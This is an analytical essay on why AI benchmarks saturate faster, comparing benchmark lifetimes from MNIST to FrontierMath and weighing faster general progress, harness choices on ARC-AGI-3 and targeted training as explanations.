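Benchmarks may saturate sooner because AI is improving faster, or because the tests and how developers use them have changed. The table lists the main intervals in order of benchmark release. Times in brackets are counted from release, and a dash means the endpoint does not apply or has no known date.

| Benchmark | Released | First score | Human baseline reached | Top systems inseparable, or test retired |
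|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 99.3% | Nearly, in 2012 (14 years) | About 2012 (14 years) |
| Switchboard test | 2000 | – | 2016 to 2022 (16 to 22 years) | – |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 71.8% | 2015 (6 years) | About 2021 (12 years) |
| SQuAD | 2016 | – | 2018 (about 2 years) | – |
| GLUE | Spring 2018 | 70.0 | June 2019 (14 months) | – |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | December 2020 (20 months) | – |
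| HellaSwag | 2019 | – | 2023 (about 4 years) | – |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9% (UnifiedQA); 43.9% (GPT-3) | December 2023 (39 months) | May 2024 (44 months) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | – | By January 2026 (58 months at most) |
| GSM8K | 2021 | – | Not by 2023 | – |
| HumanEval | 2021 | – | Not by 2023 | – |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | Late 2024 (13 months) | By April 2026 (29 months at most) |
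| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | Nearly, in 2025 (16 months at most) | February 2026 (18 months) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About the start of 2025 | Under 10% | – | Open: 38.3% in 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | – | September 2026 (14 months) |
| MirrorCode | June 2026 | 56% | – | Open |
| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 3% | – | Open: 17 of 68 problems solved by late October |

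The time to reach the human baseline fell sharply between ImageNet and GLUE, rose for HellaSwag and MMLU, and fell again with GPQA. Because some recent benchmarks are not yet saturated, the next table compares benchmarks at the same age.

| Released | Benchmarks with a dated human baseline | Baseline reached within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet | 0 of 3 |
| 2016 to 2019 | SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE, HellaSwag | 3 of 4 |
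| 2020 to 2022 | MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval | 0 of 3 |
| 2023 to 2024 | GPQA, SWE-bench Verified | 2 of 2 |

SQuAD only just meets the two-year limit, and models came close to the baseline on SWE-bench Verified without clearly passing it. Twelve benchmarks are also too few to establish a trend, especially since one new model can saturate several at once. Even so, the counts do not fit a steady decline. Benchmarks from 2020 to 2022 lasted longer than those released just before, probably because their designers reacted to GLUE by making them harder.

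### Distance and speed

A benchmark's lifetime is the distance models have to cover to reach the endpoint, divided by the speed at which they cover it. In the terms that Ho and colleagues use, the distance is the gap between the capability a model needs at the endpoint, *C*\*, and the capability of the best model at release, *C*₀. If capability grows by *g* a year, the interval is

$$T = \frac{C^* - C_0}{g}$$

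Designers and evaluators influence the distance, and model developers influence the speed.

| Factor | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the questions | Distance | At a *b* (yearly rise in log-odds) of 2, a test that starts at 5% takes twice as long to reach 90% as one that starts at 40% |
| Scoring protocol | Distance | A better scaffold raised GPT-4's score on part of SWE-bench from 2.7% to 28.3% |
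| Endpoint | Distance | MMLU lasted 30 months measured to 80%, and 44 months to loss of separation |
| Ceiling | Distance | Errors in about 6.5% of MMLU's questions put scores much above 93% out of honest reach |
| Growth in general capability | Speed | Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after |
| Release cadence | Speed, as the public sees it | More frequent releases save five months at most, and only once |
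| Training aimed at the test | Speed on that test | Outsiders cannot measure it directly |

A narrower spread of difficulty among the questions shortens the distance too.

The Epoch Capabilities Index lets us measure a benchmark's lifetime in capability points as well as months. The index rescales Ho and colleagues' capability numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The last column below shows how much the best index score rose between a benchmark's release and the time when the benchmark stopped separating the top models or OpenAI stopped reporting it. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, except those for MMLU, which come from an earlier edition because it goes back further.

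| Benchmark | Lifetime | Rise in the best index score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44 months | More than 24 points |
| GPQA | 29 months at most | 32 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | 26 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 14 months | About 18 points |

Tier 4's lifetime was half of GPQA's, but the index rose at nearly the same pace during both, by about 13 points a year for GPQA and 15 for Tier 4. Roughly four-fifths of the shortening therefore came from a smaller rise in the index between release and saturation, and a fifth from faster general progress. This is surprising because Tier 4 had the lower first score and looked much further from saturation. A narrow range of difficulty among its problems could explain this, as could mathematics improving faster than the average skill in the index, whether from deliberate training or not.

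The MMLU figures support the opposite conclusion. MMLU lasted as long as it did partly because the best models were improving slowly. In its last 14 months, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the best index score rose by less than three points. The index has no values for models from before December 2021, so the 24 points leave out the first 15 months after MMLU's release.

These point counts are approximate. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual models are often five or six points wide, and the Tier 4 figure relies on the index's trend line for September 2026. The index is built from benchmark scores, so fast progress on a test it includes also raises the index.

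### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Comparing successive tests by the same makers removes some of the differences between benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI series of puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, dates the first version to 2019 and describes the first two as tests of "static reasoning". In the third version, models play unfamiliar games and have to discover the rules and goals.

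| Version | Released | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Low scores for about five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 84.6% in February 2026, after 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, after about five months |

The best score at ARC-AGI-3's release was 0.50%, so the benchmark was not easy for the models of the day. The drop from five years to 11 months is too large for general progress alone to explain easily. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 14 points on the index, fewer than any benchmark in the table above. However, its endpoint is a score of 84.6%, while the others are measured until they stopped separating models or were retired, which usually happens later.

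Whether ARC-AGI-3 has shortened the interval again depends on how evaluators run it. The test presents games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI system for exploring such games, counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that only the organisers run, and 55 private ones for a competition. Models score points for using few actions, compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, defines the score for a level roughly as

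$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* the number the model used. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. Later levels count for more, and each game's score cannot exceed 100%.

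Squaring the ratio makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished every level with 14 times as many actions as people would score about 0.5%, and so could a model that hardly finished any. The early OpenAI models probably failed to finish most levels, since OpenAI describes GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4%, as barely able to play.

Both September scores are for GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they come from two different harnesses, the programs that pass information between the model and the game. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the visible notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, as OpenAI's own products do. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

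| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July. That comparison mixes the two harnesses, and TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

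*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and summaries. At a *b* of 2, the increase equals about eight months of progress without any change to the model, although ARC-AGI-3's score is not a simple share of correct answers. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra showed an effect in the same direction.

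The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with that interface. The 99.9% score is a better measure of what customers could get from Astra. It is arguably also closer to the conditions of the human test, since people remember why they made their earlier moves.

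ARC-AGI-3 was saturated in about five months on the Provider Adapter but was not yet saturated on the Standard harness, where scores were still below the 84.6% that models reached on ARC-AGI-2 after 11 months. A fair measure of time to saturation would use the same harness at release and at saturation, but the 0.50% score at release did not come from the Provider Adapter. The rise from 0.50% to 99.9% therefore reflects both better models and an easier way of taking the test.

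The human baseline is also debatable. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. On the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score only 48%, because many people need more actions than the median or do not finish. By that standard, Astra has probably passed people on both harnesses, though the estimate may come from different games.

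Other benchmark series give mixed results. SuperGLUE lasted about six months longer than GLUE, while scores on SWE-bench Pro rose about twice as fast as scores on SWE-bench Verified. Because a successor always comes out later than the original, these comparisons cannot separate changes in the tests from changes in AI.

### Whether old and new tests sped up together

The timing of progress offers a more direct check. If AI itself had sped up, scores on older tests with room left to improve should have started rising faster at the same time as scores on new ones. They would have kept rising at their earlier pace if only the design of new benchmarks had changed.

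Epoch AI has run models from different years on the same questions, so the difficulty stays fixed. The table gives the best score at the start and end of each period, with the yearly rise in log-odds, *b*.

| Period | OTIS Mock AIME | *b* | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to July 2024 | 1% to 10% | 1.8 | – | – |
| July to December 2024 | 10% to 73% | 7.9 | 1% to 9% | 5.7 |
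| December 2024 to August 2025 | 73% to 91% | 2.1 | 9% to 27% | 2.1 |

Scores on both tests jumped in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, even though one test was quite hard for models by then and the other extremely hard. Scores on GPQA, which came out a year earlier, also rose fastest in the period to late 2024 and more slowly afterwards. ARC-AGI-1's five years of low scores also ended in late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on it in the expensive run that Eriksson and colleagues mention.

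A change in benchmark design cannot explain why tests from 2019, 2023 and 2024 all saturated at the same time. The table also suggests that much of the speed-up was a single jump. On OTIS Mock AIME, the rate after December 2024 was close to the rate before July 2024. The earlier rate is uncertain because it depends on a score of 1%, which is rounded and based on very few correct answers. Rounding alone, however, would not move that rate outside a range of about 1.5 to 2.3.

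A one-time jump in AI capabilities shortens the time to saturation only for benchmarks that have been released but not yet saturated when it happens, while a lasting speed-up in progress also shortens it for later benchmarks.

The evidence from MATH is less clear. The benchmark contains 12,500 competition mathematics problems, 5,000 of them in the test set. The best result rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 96.4% on the 500-question subset by late 2025. In January 2026 the first and third models on Vals AI's *MATH 500* were two questions apart, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. The average *b* over the whole period was about 1.3, higher than MMLU's and lower than GPQA's.

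According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, models' scores on MATH rose by an average of 34 percentage points a year, compared with nine on MMLU. The best scores followed a straight line, with no visible change of pace in 2024. But a constant rise in percentage points becomes steeper in log-odds as scores approach 100%. At 34 points a year, the log-odds slope *b* is about 1.4 at a score of 50% and 3.8 at 90%. If capability had grown steadily and all the questions had been equally hard, the curve would have flattened near the top, but it did not.

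The test's design could also produce the straight line. MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, and if difficulty is spread evenly, steady progress raises the score steadily. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* uses only the 1,324 hardest test problems because models had not yet saturated them, which shows how uneven the test's difficulty is. MATH scores therefore neither confirm nor rule out a speed-up in 2024.

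Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a broader version of the timing check to four measures: Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index that includes MATH Level 5, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning programs. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and compared how well they predicted the next six months.

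On the first three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate. To keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, Epoch AI filled in the days between releases with a straight line, and the result held.

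WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a modest change.

### General measures of progress

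Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons are useful here because neither depends on when a particular benchmark saturates. Epoch AI found that the best index score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 15.5 points a year compared with 8.3. The 90% interval for the ratio is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1. A line with one bend scored better than a straight line in 80% to 90% of 2,000 resamplings of the data, depending on the criterion.

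Epoch AI estimated that the bend happened between March 2023 and August 2024, before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The early date may be a side effect of the method, which joined the two trend lines at the bend, so a sudden jump in late 2024 would move the estimated bend earlier. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI let the lines separate and estimated progress of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, with a gap of nearly five points between the lines in September 2024. At the non-reasoning rate, that gap equals about nine months of progress.

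The choice of starting point also affects how slow the earlier period looks. Index scores rose 22 points in the 15 months between Google DeepMind's Gopher (104, December 2021) and GPT-4 (126), as fast as in any period since. Over the next 15 months, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score rose by only about four points. Part of the acceleration after 2024 may therefore be a return to an earlier pace after an unusually slow period following GPT-4. This is uncertain, since Gopher's score could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution about all estimates from before 2023.

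The newer analysis also finds that the best reasoning models have improved at a steady rate since September 2024. General progress sped up around 2024 and has since kept roughly the same pace, so it cannot explain a further drop in time to saturation between benchmarks released in 2025 and those released in 2026.

METR's figures also point to faster progress. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, estimates that the length of tasks models can complete has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The update also added longer tasks and removed faulty ones, which accounts for some of the difference from METR's earlier estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20%. That would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only about four days, because 20% is small compared with eight doublings in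 two years. The larger problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its series cannot show whether the pace has changed since early 2026.

The agreement between the index and the time horizons is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and both use tasks chosen by people who know what current models can do. Skills that are easy to train and to mark automatically will feature in both measures and improve quickly in both. Epoch AI itself warns that progress on harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much.

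The website Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The benchmark part of the estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models. Even if the doubling is real and spreads to other companies, it is too recent to explain any of the intervals above except perhaps the shortest.

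### What each explanation can account for

Benchmarks seem to last only months now partly because people count only those that have already saturated. No benchmark released since the start of 2025 is two years old, so the average time to saturation among those that have saturated must be under two years. Models passed 80% within 14 months on two of six such benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4. In the latest figures here, they remain below 80% under standard conditions on the other four (Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-3, MirrorCode and FrontierMath Erdős). This bias cannot explain the difference in lifetime between benchmarks that have all had time to saturate, such as MMLU and GPQA.

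Easier questions are unlikely to explain the faster saturation. Models' first scores on new benchmarks have mostly fallen over time, from 70% on GLUE to 39% on GPQA and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Contest problems provide another check because their difficulty depends on human competitors. Epoch AI rated such problems by combining two scales that mathematics coaches and competition websites use. Publicly available models solved more than 95% of problems at ratings up to 5, and GPT-5 solved more than 67% at ratings of 6 and 7. Models have improved on problems that nobody wrote with AI in mind, although contest mathematics is one of the skills that companies have worked on most.

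Models can score low on a new benchmark and still be close to saturating it, as they were with Tier 4. Part of the recent drop in time to saturation may therefore come from narrower tests, even if their questions are much harder.

Faster progress explains some of the shortening after 2024, but not all of it. If general progress nearly doubled in speed, a benchmark that would have lasted three years would last about 20 months, or between 12 and 28 months across Epoch AI's interval. That acceleration alone could not reduce three years to five months. It also came too late to explain the largest drop in the record, from 14 years or more for MNIST and Switchboard to 14 months for GLUE in 2019. Pretraining on general text explains that drop better.

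Targeted training is the hardest explanation to measure because its effects look like fast progress on the tests that developers care about. The contrast between WeirdML V2 and the three accelerating measures would be expected if developers had trained mainly for mathematics and programming, but it would also appear if reasoning models were generally better and WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools kept them from using that ability. Rerunning WeirdML with more attempts would help distinguish these explanations. If reasoning models then pulled ahead as they have elsewhere, the limits would be the more likely cause of the contrast. Otherwise, the speed-up would look more like a result of what developers chose to train.
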